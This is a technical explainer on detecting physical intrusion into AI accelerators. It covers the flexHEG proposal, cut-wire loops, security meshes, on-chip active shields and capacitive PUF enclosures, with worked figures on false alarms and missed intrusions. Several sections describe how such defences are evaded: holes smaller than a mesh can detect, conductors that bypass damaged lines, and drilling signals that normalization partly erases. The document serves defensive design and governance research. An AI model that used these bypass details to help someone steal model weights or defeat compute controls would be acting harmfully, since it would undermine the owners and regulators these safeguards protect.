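# Detecting physical intrusion into AI chips: telling an attack from an ordinary event

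## What an intrusion detector on an AI chip protects, and the decision it has to make

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models, most often a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). An intrusion detector for such a chip consists of sensors in or around the hardware and a circuit that reads them. It detects when someone opens, drills into, probes or otherwise tampers with the hardware. Engineers have built similar detectors for decades. Cash machines, card readers and hardware security modules (sealed devices that hold cryptographic keys for banks and others) can erase their secrets when someone drills through the case. Detection is harder for AI chips because data centres are hot and vibrate, the power sometimes fails, and technicians open machines to fix them. Any of these can disturb a sensor, and much of the difficulty is telling them apart from an attack.

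### What an intruder would want

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who loads them onto another machine has a copy of the model. A thief needs to steal them only once, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a single compromised device could be enough.

An intrusion detector also protects cryptographic keys. An accelerator can hold a private key and use it for attestation, which means signing statements about its identity and condition that a remote party can check. An exporter could use attestation to confirm that chips sold to one country have stayed there. Servers at known locations send each chip a challenge and time the signed reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out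 in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that this scheme depends on the owner never reading the key. An owner who could read it could copy it onto a second machine, leave that machine in the permitted country to answer the challenges, and take the real chip elsewhere.

A detector can also protect mechanisms that limit what a chip does. Under a licensing scheme, a chip performs a set amount of computation and then stops, or slows down, until it receives a new signed licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of independent "security blocks", each made of fewer than 40,000 transistors, across each accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat many off-switches. An attacker need not read any secret to get around such limits, since resetting a counter might be enough.

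Encryption protects only some of this. It works well for data in storage or on a cable, but an ordinary accelerator has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them, and the decryption key has to be somewhere on the device too. While the key is in use, it passes along internal wires and sits in registers, where someone with laboratory equipment may be able to read it. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, writes that they require heavy computation and that physical attacks remain possible. For usage rules, a purely mathematical alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation ran as claimed without revealing its contents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, considers such proofs far too computationally demanding for AI at present.

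Software checks are vulnerable because they run on hardware the attacker is holding. Many chips check for the manufacturer's signature before starting firmware, but on a chip without countermeasures, a brief, well-timed electrical disturbance can make the check pass when it should fail.

The strongest protection in wide use is confidential computing, in which the processor runs a customer's work in a walled-off region (a trusted execution environment) that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to see into. Physical attacks published in 2025 undermined these protections on current processors from all three major chipmakers, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's version did not claim to withstand sophisticated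 physical tampering.

Manufacturers have since extended the encryption. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection between them, VentureBeat reports. That should leave an intruder less to read on the wires between chips, but it doesn't detect the intruder or address attacks on the chip itself. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting valuable models, calls for accelerators that keep a model safe even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

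### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed plan for putting an AI accelerator inside a guarded boundary is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. It first appeared in an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, which assumes that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be confident that nobody will get away with breaking them. Petrie and Aarne worked out the engineering in a longer study for ARIA, a British government research funder.

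The design has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is small and open to public audit. It monitors what the accelerator is doing, checks it against agreed rules, and signs a certificate if the rules hold. In stricter versions it can also block the accelerator from running. The surrounding enclosure stops people from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit or feeding it false measurements. The two parts are deliberately separate, partly because mutually suspicious parties might each want to build one.

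Designers can draw the boundary around one chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit tightly around a particular product. But they contain more parts that will break, and one successful breach reaches more chips. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the boundary must also let air, liquid or at least heat pass through while keeping tools out.

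Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, including that the enclosure should resist invasive attack and that false positives should be rare. They give rough figures for how much extra cost a data centre might accept (1 to 2% in typical circumstances, perhaps 5% if regulation demands it). But they give the false-positive goal only one sentence and no target rate, even though that rate determines whether the enclosure would be practical to use.

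### Resistance, evidence, detection, response

People often call hardware "tamper-proof" when they mean one of several weaker properties. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the manual for a line of hardware security modules, uses four terms with different meanings.

Tamper resistance makes an intrusion harder. One Entrust model has its electronics buried in epoxy, which an attacker must remove without wrecking them. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it pushes the cost of an attack beyond the budget of some relevant attackers, but not all. Tamper evidence lets an inspector see later that someone has broken in. Epoxy provides this too, since it is hard to remove and replace without leaving marks. Neither property requires electricity or a decision by the device.

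In tamper detection, sensors register an intrusion while it happens or at the next start-up. Tamper response is what the device then does, such as erasing its keys so that nobody can recover them (zeroization) or permanently disabling itself.

One technique falls between the last two. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a measurement of random manufacturing variation, which a device can turn into a secret key. If the variation is in the enclosure wall, damaging the wall changes the measurement and the device can no longer derive the key. This requires no battery. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key might take seconds, compared with milliseconds for active sensing, so a PUF alone may react too late to an attack on a running machine. Designers also still have to choose how much drift in the measurement to tolerate, which is another form of the detection problem.

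### From disturbance to response

In every detector of this kind, a physical disturbance changes a sensor reading, a rule turns the reading into a decision, and the decision may trigger a response. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes a low-cost example built by Jan Sebastian Götte and Björn Scheuermann. It monitors a mesh, a dense pattern of fine conductors laid over a case so that a hole should break or disturb some of them. The circuit sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes, which together form a fingerprint. Damage adds an echo, so software compares each new fingerprint with the old one. If enough successive measurements show a significant change, the device wipes its data.

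The circuit was sensitive enough to register the touch of an oscilloscope probe, but it also registered changes in temperature. A reading is evidence of a disturbance, which can have several causes, and intrusion is usually the rarest. The rule in the third link, the trigger, has to distinguish intrusion from the other causes using only that evidence, generally by comparing the reading with a threshold. One such rule, from Götte and Scheuermann, requires several suspicious readings in a row. This reduces mistakes but adds a delay in which an attacker can keep working.

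The trigger can raise a false alarm by firing on a benign event, meaning anything that disturbs a sensor without hostile intent. It can also miss an intrusion by not firing when someone gets in. Lowering the threshold makes missed intrusions less likely but false alarms more likely.

False alarms harm the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false alarm rate that looks tiny for one chip can still cause trouble in a cluster of thousands. For example, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s over 54 days, or about 2,400 chip-years. If each chip's detector gave a false alarm once a century on average, the run would have had about 24 of them. Petrie and Aarne note that this run had 466 interruptions anyway, so 24 more would hardly matter if each only forced a restart. If each destroyed a chip, the owner would have lost 24 working chips. If each boundary instead enclosed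 a rack of 72 chips, with the same false alarm rate per boundary, the expected loss would be the same, but each false alarm would destroy a whole rack, and the chance of losing at least one rack would be slightly more than one in four.

A missed intrusion harms whoever was relying on the secret or the rule, and the amount of harm depends on the target. A single missed intrusion can be enough for an attacker to steal all of a model's weights. But an attacker evading a limit on computation may have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators to get a useful amount of unlicensed computing. A detector that protects weights poorly could therefore still protect a licensing rule reasonably well, provided that the attack has to start afresh on every device.

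### Thieves, owners and rival states

The attacker's identity changes the problem a good deal, especially the question of who may legitimately open the box.

The first case is an AI company that owns its accelerators and fears thieves. The company may open its own machines whenever it likes, and it can tell the detector beforehand that a repair is coming. It bears the consequences of both false alarms and missed attacks, so it can set the threshold according to its own priorities. It has no reason to destroy a chip if erasing the keys and data is enough, but it needs an alert so that nobody puts a compromised machine back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that staff investigate whenever the signal stops. The hard case is a rogue employee who tampers with a machine during an officially approved repair, because the visit looks exactly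 like ordinary maintenance.

When an exporter sells chips on condition that the buyer obeys certain rules, the detector may have to guard against the buyer. Chip security has traditionally protected the user, but O'Gara and colleagues stress that here the user may be the attacker. The buyer controls the room, the power supply and the cooling, has as much time as it wants, and could use any repair as cover for tampering. False alarms hurt the buyer and missed intrusions hurt the exporter, so the exporter will want a more sensitive trigger than the buyer will. But frequent false alarms would help a dishonest buyer by supplying an innocent explanation for every dead chip. Only someone the exporter trusts can legitimately open the enclosure, if anyone can. Petrie and Aarne lean towards enclosures that nobody opens once they are shut, perhaps with spare accelerators inside to replace those that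 fail.

The problem is hardest when two states are checking each other, which is also the setting where Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see flexHEG's most distinctive advantages. A state can assign hundreds of specialists to an attack. It may also have helped design the enclosure, and could have left a weakness in it. Neither side will accept the other's technicians working alone, so opening the enclosure would presumably require both sides to be present, or an inspector whom both accept.

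The defender's odds improve if the cheating state minds being caught, which makes it what security researchers call a covert adversary. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues, about secret data leaks from a monitored data centre, that a party that loses everything if caught once must succeed every time, as defenders usually must. If a detector catches only one intrusion in ten, an attacker who must open ten devices escapes notice about 35% of the time, and one who must open a hundred almost never does. These figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, which a state would work hard to avoid by perfecting its method on a purchased sample.

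Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes from considerations like these that the right standard is tamper evidence backed by inspection like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This is persuasive for covert cheating, but it does not cover a state that decides to break the agreement openly, since such a state has no reason to care what an inspector finds. For that case, Petrie and Aarne require the enclosure to disable the accelerator before the attacker can remove the guarantee. But a mechanism that can disable thousands of accelerators is also a danger. They warn that a state might hide a back door in the system to sabotage its rival's chips, and the sabotage would look like a wave of false alarms.

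### What existed in 2024, and what exists now

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems of their field. Cooling and fast data links have to cross the enclosure's boundary, and nobody had shown how to manage that affordably and at scale on the most powerful accelerators. They also found little evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. They posed three research questions: how to reconcile anti-tamper methods with the performance these chips need, how secure the existing methods are, and how to add self-destruction. None of the questions mentions false alarms, although a false alarm becomes expensive when it can trigger self-destruction.

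Companies already sell products for ordinary computing that detect intrusion and respond to it. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating (level 4) under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model, and the makers disclose little about how the defences work. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The Private Machines product is the closest in form to what an AI data centre would need. HashiCorp describes it in a partner listing as a complete server for cloud workloads. PHYSEC, a German firm, sells enclosure monitoring for industrial plants and remote radar sites. None of this carries over directly to accelerators. O'Gara and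 colleagues explain that much of the research behind such defences concerned smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package.

At least one company, the start-up TamperSec, is developing enclosures specifically for AI accelerators. According to a recruitment notice that jonathan h posted on LessWrong, its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to a chip. The notice also advertised for engineers to design tamper-detection elements, including sensor layers. A job advertisement is weak evidence that an enclosure works, and this one suggests that the company is still building its sensors. At the chip level, AMD has a design in which a second die protects the first.

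Ansari's April 2026 survey suggests that the wider field has moved slowly. It sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and places on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG designs, in the class that still requires research and has no working prototype. It also repeats an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips included the technology. Counting from the survey's date, that means late 2031 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but even their roadmap begins with an enclosure that only leaves evidence of tampering. It treats an enclosure that can respond to a hostile state as a possible separate project.

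## Tripwires: switches, wires and meshes that signal when they break

The simplest electrical intrusion detector is a wire that runs around the enclosure and carries a small current. Cutting the wire stops the current, and a circuit detects this and raises an alarm. Makers of hardware security modules have refined this design since at least the 1980s, and many of their best products still use it, with far more wire and a better way of measuring it.

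### The cut-wire circuit

One end of the wire connects to electrical ground. The other connects to a sensing point, which a large resistor joins to a battery. While the wire is intact, it holds the sensing point close to zero volts. When someone cuts it, the sensing point rises to the battery's voltage. A logic gate then sets a latch, a one-bit memory that keeps its value until another signal clears it, and the latch's output starts the response. The latch is necessary because the cut ends can touch again a millisecond later, and without it the alarm would stop when the voltage dropped back.

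Such a circuit needs hardly any power, which matters because the enclosure has to protect its contents while the machine is unplugged. With a 3-volt battery and a one-megohm resistor, the loop draws three microamps, or about 26 milliamp-hours a year, and an ordinary coin cell holds around 220. But Obermaier and Immler write in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) that the low power a battery can supply conflicts with the need for a sensitive measurement.

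An optical fibre can replace the wire, with a light source at one end and a receiver at the other. Breaking the fibre cuts off the light, and laying a piece of metal across the break does not restore it. Nuclear inspectors use a monitored cable in one of their electronic seals (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022, *Can't Touch This*). A mesh protects the unit that monitors the cable, because an intruder could otherwise attack its electronics directly.

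A lid switch is the same loop with a gap that the closed lid bridges. In early bank security modules, according to the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, the power supply to the key memory ran through several lid switches, with no latch or logic in between. Opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Maintenance crews therefore destroyed the keys every time they changed the batteries, and the bank's staff reloaded them afterwards. This was manageable for a bank with a few modules, but it would be a lot of work for a cluster of thousands of accelerators.

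Lid switches are still common. Some ordinary servers have one, and *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a commercial security module with a removable cover and an internal switch that wipes its secrets. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) examines a more elaborate version, the HP Atalla module. Its two covers press on the circuit board, and prying them apart relieves the pressure and opens several contacts.

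The 2024 flexHEG memo describes this detector for AI accelerators in a single line, as a hard-wired chassis-intrusion mechanism such as an active mesh in the style of FIPS 140. In an active mesh, a circuit continuously drives and checks the mesh's lines. The sequence would be the same as for the cut wire, except that the response would permanently disable the chip. The memo suggests doing this with nanothermite, a fast-burning mixture containing powdered metal.

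The memo also rules out any reliance on external power. One of its options is a circuit that needs power to prevent ignition, so the device destroys itself when the supply runs out. In that version, a drill, a cracked solder joint or a flat battery could each trigger self-destruction.

### Entry that leaves the circuit closed

A plain wire loop detects only whether current can flow from one end to the other. If another conductor carries the current around a damaged section, the circuit stays closed and the alarm doesn't go off. The loop also can't detect an intruder who enters where there is no wire.

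For µABYSS, a design from the mid-1980s, IBM engineers wound thin nichrome wire loosely around the electronics and set everything in epoxy. They expected milling, etching or laser cutting to break the wire. But the circuit measured the wire, not the epoxy, and *Tamper Resistance* explains that slow erosion could remove the epoxy while leaving the wire intact and still carrying current.

Later IBM designs made the conductor hard to separate from its surroundings. In the IBM 4758, four overlapping zig-zag conductors ran through a urethane sheet, and the resin poured around the sheet was chemically similar to it, so an attacker cutting into the module would have had trouble even finding the conductors. The chapter's author and students tried to attack the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, although they found serious flaws in the banking software that ran on it.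 One team's failure is weak evidence that the hardware was secure, but it counts for more because the team was capable and had years to try.

The wire's material and layout matter as well as its amount. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, rates ordinary printed circuit boards as only moderately secure, because copper lines at regular intervals are easy to locate and connect to. Weingart prefers flexible sheets with lines of conductive paste. The sheet's uneven surface hides the lines, and a tool is likely to break them before fully exposing them.

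### How fine a mesh has to be

A mesh covers the whole surface with a long line folded back and forth (a serpentine) to detect entry in places a single wire would miss. Its geometry determines the smallest hole it can detect.

Let each line have width *w*, and let the pattern repeat at a pitch *p*, measured from the left edge of one line to the left edge of the next. The gap between lines is then *p* − *w*. A hole severs a line only if it spans the line's full width. The worst case for the defender is a hole that starts just inside the left edge of one line, so that a sliver of that line survives and still conducts. To sever the next line instead, the hole has to reach that line's far edge, which is a distance *p* + *w* away. So the smallest hole that is certain to sever a line, wherever it falls, has the diameter

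*d* = *p* + *w*.

Immler and colleagues built a cover from flexible circuit board, 140 mm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick, with lines and gaps each 100 micrometres (µm) wide. The pitch is therefore 200 µm and *d* is 300 µm. The cover has two layers of lines that cross each other. The rule holds in each layer separately, so a 300 µm hole destroys at least one line in each, or two in total. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) gives the same minimum for such a hole.

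If two layers run in the same direction, the designer can place the lower lines under the gaps of the upper ones. Seen from above, the lines then leave no gaps, so the effective pitch shrinks to *w* and *d* falls to 2*w*. Immler and colleagues use this case to interpret a payment-industry test requirement that specifies lines of 6 mil, or about 150 µm. For those lines, *d* is also roughly 300 µm.

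Commercial meshes are often coarser. In the talk *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, jaseg surveyed about 30 devices and found that most had features of half a millimetre or more. The figures below apply the rule to a single layer with gaps as wide as its lines.

| Mesh | Line width | Smallest hole certain to sever a line |
|---|---|---|
| Finest flexible boards that Immler and colleagues mention | 25 µm | 75 µm |
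| The cover they built | 100 µm | 300 µm |
| Typical lower end in the survey by jaseg | 0.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| HP Atalla module | 1 mm | 3 mm |

A smaller hole may still hit a line by luck. If the hole is at a random position and its diameter *d* is between *w* and *p* + *w*, the chance of severing a line in one layer is (*d* − *w*)/*p*, or 50% for a 200 µm hole in the 100 µm mesh. But an attacker need not choose the position at random, because X-rays and other imaging can reveal the layout. For this reason, the envelope on IBM's 4765 module has lines that show up poorly in such images and a pattern that varies from device to device.

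An attacker also needs more than a hole to succeed. Immler and colleagues point out that very thin drills are short, with a usable length of about 15 times their diameter. In their design, the cover's surface is 7.4 mm above the circuit board, so they assume that a useful hole must be at least half a millimetre wide. Empty space under the mesh therefore makes up for some of its coarseness.

Some unusual designs get more protection from a coarse mesh. Weingart describes printing the lines on stressed glass, which tends to shatter when pierced, so even a puncture between two lines breaks them. Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype in which a cheap circuit-board mesh spins around the protected computer, so an intruder would have to work on a moving target. An accelerometer checks that the mesh has not slowed down. However, I/O and cooling for a rack of accelerators would be awkward to fit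 through such a machine, and its bearings would add another part that wears out.

The bigger difficulty for AI hardware is the area to be covered. The length of line needed is roughly the area divided by the pitch. Immler and colleagues' cover would need about 98 metres per layer if a single line filled it. A rack 0.6 metres wide, 1.2 metres deep and 2.2 metres high has an outer surface of about 9.4 square metres, which would need 47 kilometres of line per layer at the same pitch. The openings for coolant pipes and network cables would still need some other protection.

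### Measuring the line and changing the signal

A circuit can catch a bypass by measuring the line's resistance instead of only checking that current flows. If another conductor carries the current past part of the mesh, the total resistance falls. IBM's 4758 checked its mesh for breaks, short circuits between lines and changes in conductivity.

If a conductor bypasses one centimetre of a 98-metre line, the line's resistance falls by only about one part in 10,000. Copper's resistance changes by roughly 0.4% per degree Celsius, so cooling the mesh by less than 0.03 degrees has the same effect. A threshold low enough to catch the bypass would cause constant false alarms unless the circuit could correct for temperature almost perfectly.

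Good layout makes the signal larger. Weingart recommends folding the wire back on itself or winding several strands in parallel, so that a tool touching two neighbouring wires short-circuits a long stretch of the loop. Using nichrome instead of copper also helps, because nichrome's resistance varies much less with temperature. Comparing several lines in the same sheet removes some of the remaining temperature error, because the lines warm up together, but a hot spot over one accelerator would still distort the comparison.

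A more basic limit of resistance monitoring is that the circuit measures only the total, so it cannot distinguish the original path from another with the same resistance. Immler and colleagues consider this a particular weakness in devices that can be switched off completely, because nothing measures the resistance while the attacker works. They add that a resistive line registers only changes to itself, so it misses an object that passes through a gap without touching anything. Their own cover measures the capacitance between lines, which nearby objects also alter. The echo-timing circuit that Hackaday described comes from Götte and Scheuermann's *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (2026). They write that existing monitors sacrifice either precision or low cost. The parts for their circuit cost less than €10.

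If a line always carries the same voltage, an attacker can supply that voltage from a substitute source. The circuit can detect a fixed substitute by sending an unpredictable series of bits and checking that the same bits come back. This check alone does not expose a bypass made from a piece of wire, which passes any series of bits along unchanged.

Briais, Caron and colleagues (2012), in *3D Hardware Canaries*, proposed an answer to that. Their design surrounds a sensitive part of a chip with a three-dimensional cage of wire, which passes exactly once through every point of a grid. In the full version, each grid point holds a small switch-box with a secret key, which it shares with the processor inside the cage. The processor sends in a message *m*. The first box transforms it with a cryptographic function *F*₁ and passes the result to the next, and so on through all *n* boxes. The processor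 accepts only the correct final value,

*F*ₙ(… *F*₂(*F*₁(*m*)) …).

A wire that bypasses a box also skips its calculation, so the answer comes out wrong. The boxes can also change the route between sessions, and each has up to thirty ways of connecting an input to an output. The name "canary" comes from a software defence that places a known value in memory so that an overflow will corrupt it. That defence was named after the canaries miners used to detect gas.

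The group had made a much simpler version in silicon, a passive cage 26 µm wide that spanned six metal layers and covered an eight-bit register. It had no transistors connected to it and tested whether a factory could make the shape. A large AI accelerator measures around 800 square millimetres, enough for more than a million such cages side by side. Protecting the chip's keys would not require caging all of it, since they occupy only a small part. Protecting the wires that carry model weights would mean covering a much larger area, because they run across much of the die.

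### Active shields on the chip

An active shield is a mesh of fine lines that fills the chip's own top metal layers. It sends signals through the lines and checks what arrives at the far end. Anyone trying to reach the circuits from above has to get through the lines first.

Regular stripes would make the shield easy to map. *Random Active Shield* (Briais, 2012) describes a way to avoid them with dense "spaghetti" routing. The designer lays out a grid of possible wire segments, gives each a random number, and has a computer look for a closed path that visits every point. Cutting the path into several pieces produces interleaved lines that cover the surface with no obvious order.

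Random paths take some effort to generate. In the work on cages by Briais and colleagues, one method joined small cubes and filled a grid of 125,000 points within seconds. Another method produced very irregular paths, but it took 30 hours for a grid of 512 points and found no path in three weeks for a grid of 1,000. They suggested using the irregular paths for the core and the faster method around it.

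A shield in the top metal layers leaves the back of the silicon uncovered, as in the 2012 prototype. This is a serious problem because silicon is transparent to infrared light, and Weingart notes that a laser can read and write storage cells through the back of a chip. Large processors usually sit face down in their packages, with the back of the silicon towards the heatsink, so an intruder who removes the cooler reaches the uncovered side first. These chips also distribute power through their upper metal layers, so a shield on an accelerator drawing hundreds of watts would compete with the power wiring for space.

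### Wires that break without an intruder

All these designs depend on conductors that break easily, and ordinary use breaks them too. *Tamper Resistance* says that vibration, power transients and electromagnetic interference cause trouble for security modules, and that temperature is the worst.

Vibration from fans and pumps mostly affects connectors. The two halves of a contact rub together, wear and oxidise, until eventually the contact opens briefly whenever it is shaken. The latch turns each brief opening into a lasting alarm. A designer can filter out many of these alarms by setting the latch only after the circuit has stayed open for, say, ten milliseconds, though this slows the response, as filtering usually does.

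Temperature damages the lines more slowly. Copper, solder and plastic expand by different amounts, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the places where they meet. A crack may open only when the machine is hot and close when it cools, so the loop can set off an alarm and then pass a technician's test. The IBM 4765 had an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C, and the air leaving a busy AI server is often hotter.

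Corrosion thins a line over months, and in damp conditions metal can grow between two lines and short them together. Measuring a thinning line's resistance would show it rising gradually, but a continuity check detects the damage only when the line breaks, which looks like a sudden cut.

A finer mesh makes all of these problems worse. Immler and colleagues could have ordered 25 µm lines but stayed with 100 µm, because manufacturing defects cause breaks and short circuits, and fewer covers would have been usable. With 25 µm lines and gaps, the same cover would need about 390 metres of line per layer instead of 98.

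Large enclosures need longer lines, which are more likely to break by accident. If a 98-metre layer breaks by accident once in a thousand years, and the risk is proportional to length, a rack with 47 kilometres of the same line would have an accidental break about every two years. Real breaks would cluster at connectors and bends, but a rack-sized mesh would also have many of those.

The basic circuit cannot distinguish these cases from an intrusion, because an open line puts the same voltage on the sensing point whether a drill or a fatigued solder joint opened it. Adjusting the threshold does not help, because the signal has only two values. Reading many lines separately does help. A 300 µm hole in Immler and colleagues' cover breaks lines in both layers, and those lines cross at the hole. A fatigue crack more often opens one line, while a bad connector may open several that are far apart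 on the sheet but share a plug. These patterns are only clues, since a smaller hole can break a single line, just as a crack does.

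## Reading the enclosure's electrical fingerprint: when drilling and heat look alike

Two lines that cross without touching store a small electric charge. The amount they store per volt, called their capacitance, depends on their exact shape and spacing. Drilling and heat both change the capacitance, but usually by different amounts and in different patterns. Measuring it therefore gives a detector more information than checking only whether a line is broken.

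Researchers in Germany, later with colleagues in Singapore, built two enclosures on this principle. *B-TREPID* (2018) describes an envelope that wraps around a whole circuit board. The other enclosure is the flexible cover by Immler and colleagues, with the 100 µm lines mentioned in the previous section. It goes over the top or bottom of a board and is called COVER in later work. Both enclosures serve as PUFs, so the secret key comes from the mesh.

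### From crossed electrodes to a key

The copper mesh forms 16 electrodes in each of two layers, separated by a thin sheet of plastic. One layer carries a test signal and the other picks it up. Every driven electrode crosses every receiving one, making 256 pairings. In COVER, each pairing consists of about 1,800 crossings with a combined capacitance of around 50 picofarads. Etching leaves the copper slightly uneven, so the capacitance varies a little between pairings and between covers in a way the factory can't control.

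These differences amount to less than 0.3% of the capacitance, and small errors in the amplifiers would swamp them if the circuit measured each capacitance separately and subtracted. Instead it drives two neighbouring electrodes at once with the same 33 kHz sine wave, inverted on one of them, and measures the current that reaches a single receiving electrode. If the two capacitances were equal, their currents would cancel. Otherwise the current that remains is

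|*I*| = 2π*f* · *V* · |Δ*C*|,

where *f* is the frequency, *V* the amplitude of the signal and Δ*C* the difference between the two capacitances. The 16 driven electrodes make 8 pairs, and 8 pairs measured against 16 receivers give 128 differential capacitances. The circuit reports each one on a scale from −10,000 to +10,000 points, where a point is about 13 attofarads (13 billionths of a billionth of a farad). Across 115 covers, the values had a standard deviation of 2,241 points.

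The manufacturer measures the enclosure's 128 values once, at enrolment, and encrypts the device's secrets with a key tied to them. At each start-up, a processor inside the enclosure checks for broken or shorted electrodes, measures the values again, derives the key and decrypts the secrets. The device does not store the key while the power is off. If someone drills into the enclosure during that time, the values change and the processor can't derive the correct key, so this protection doesn't need a battery-powered alarm.

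The difficulty is that every bit of the key has to be the same each time the owner switches the machine on, whether the room is cold or hot.

### What heat and a drill do to the values

Garb and colleagues analysed measurements of COVER to compare ordinary disturbances with drilling. In 200 consecutive readings of the same undisturbed cover, noise alone produced a standard deviation of 129 points.

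Between −20 and 60 °C, most values differed from their 20 °C readings by no more than 700 points. The largest shift was 1,500 points, at 60 °C. Heat also widened the spread of the 128 values, raising their standard deviation by 207 points, while a drilled hole raised it by 787. All these figures describe the data after a correction called normalization.

The spread differs by a factor of nearly four between drilling and heat, but it summarizes 128 values at once. The drilling figure also appears to come from a single attack, which disturbed the values of two electrode pairs. The ranges for individual values overlap. Heat can move a value by 1,500 points, while Immler and colleagues count a value as destroyed once it has moved by 500.

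The pattern of changes distinguishes drilling from heat better than their size does. Heat shifts nearly every value slightly, while a 0.3 mm hole severs at least one electrode in each layer. The severed driven electrode spoils all 16 values measured with its pair, and the severed receiver spoils one value for each of the 8 pairs. One value belongs to both sets, so the hole spoils at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 values, or 18% of the total. Immler and colleagues found more damage than this when they drilled real covers. A hole near the middle of a driven electrode changed 47 values enough to alter the key. Another, near the beginning of an electrode, changed all but one value because it left a long piece of copper without a proper ground connection.

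Their evidence on ordinary conditions is more limited. They tested temperature on three covers with one measuring board, before final assembly and without the resin that would hold everything in place. They also aged covers artificially through several cycles of drying at 110 °C and exposure to humid air at 90 °C. Most values returned to within 30 points of their starting values. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, where the unsecured material had expanded and strained the copper.

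### What normalization removes

Normalization computes the mean of the 16 values that share a driven pair and subtracts it from each. The means differ between pairs for reasons unrelated to the key, such as slightly thicker copper on one side of the sheet. Heat also acts mainly by shifting these means, so the subtraction removes much of its effect.

Normalization also removes part of the attack's signal. If a cut in a driven electrode lowers all 16 values of its group by the same amount, the mean falls by that amount too, and subtracting the mean erases the shift. A severed receiving electrode shifts only one value in each group. If that shift is 4,000 points, the mean moves by 4,000/16 = 250, so the affected value keeps 3,750 points of its shift and the other 15 each move by 250 in the opposite direction. Real cuts do not shift a group perfectly evenly, so some of the signal from damaged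 driven electrodes survives too. In the attack that Garb and colleagues analysed, the hole widened the spread by 3,295 points before normalization and by 787 after it, a reduction of about three quarters.

Measuring electrodes in pairs has a similar side effect, because damage that affects both electrodes in a pair alike partly cancels out. In one of Immler and colleagues' tests, a hole through one electrode shifted its group by more than 10,000 points. When they widened the hole so that it also cut the paired electrode, the shift fell to just under 4,000, which was still far larger than any shift caused by heat.

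### A worked example with 500-point intervals

A key consists of exact symbols, so the processor has to round each value, a step called quantization. Immler and colleagues divide the scale into 40 intervals of about 500 points and use the interval's number as the symbol. At enrolment, the device stores how far each value lies from the centre of its interval, and it subtracts that distance from later readings. While conditions stay the same, every reading therefore scatters around the centre of an interval, with about 250 points of room on each side.

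For a single reading, with noise of 129 points, that margin is 250/129 = 1.94 standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 95% of readings stay within the margin. With 128 values, the remaining 5% produce about seven wrong symbols at a typical start-up, even without heat or an intruder.

Averaging ten readings reduces the noise to 39 points and the margin becomes 6.4 standard deviations, so noise alone almost never changes a symbol. Immler and colleagues chose the width with this averaging in mind. They allowed 3.29 standard deviations of noise and 130 points of heat drift on each side:

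2 × 3.29 × 39 + 2 × 130 ≈ 517 points.

The drift allowance looks too small. It was the largest drift in one group of 16 values considered representative, but Garb and colleagues found much larger shifts in data from the same project.

| Disturbance | Shift (points) | Effect on a centred value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a single reading (one standard deviation) | 129 | Same symbol |
| Noise after averaging ten readings (one standard deviation) | 39 | Same symbol |
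| Heat, according to Immler and colleagues | Under 130 | Same symbol |
| Heat, most values in Garb and colleagues | Up to 700 | Up to 1 interval away |
| Heat, largest value in Garb and colleagues | 1,500 | 3 intervals away |
| A value that Immler and colleagues count as destroyed by a hole | 500 or more | 1 interval or more away |

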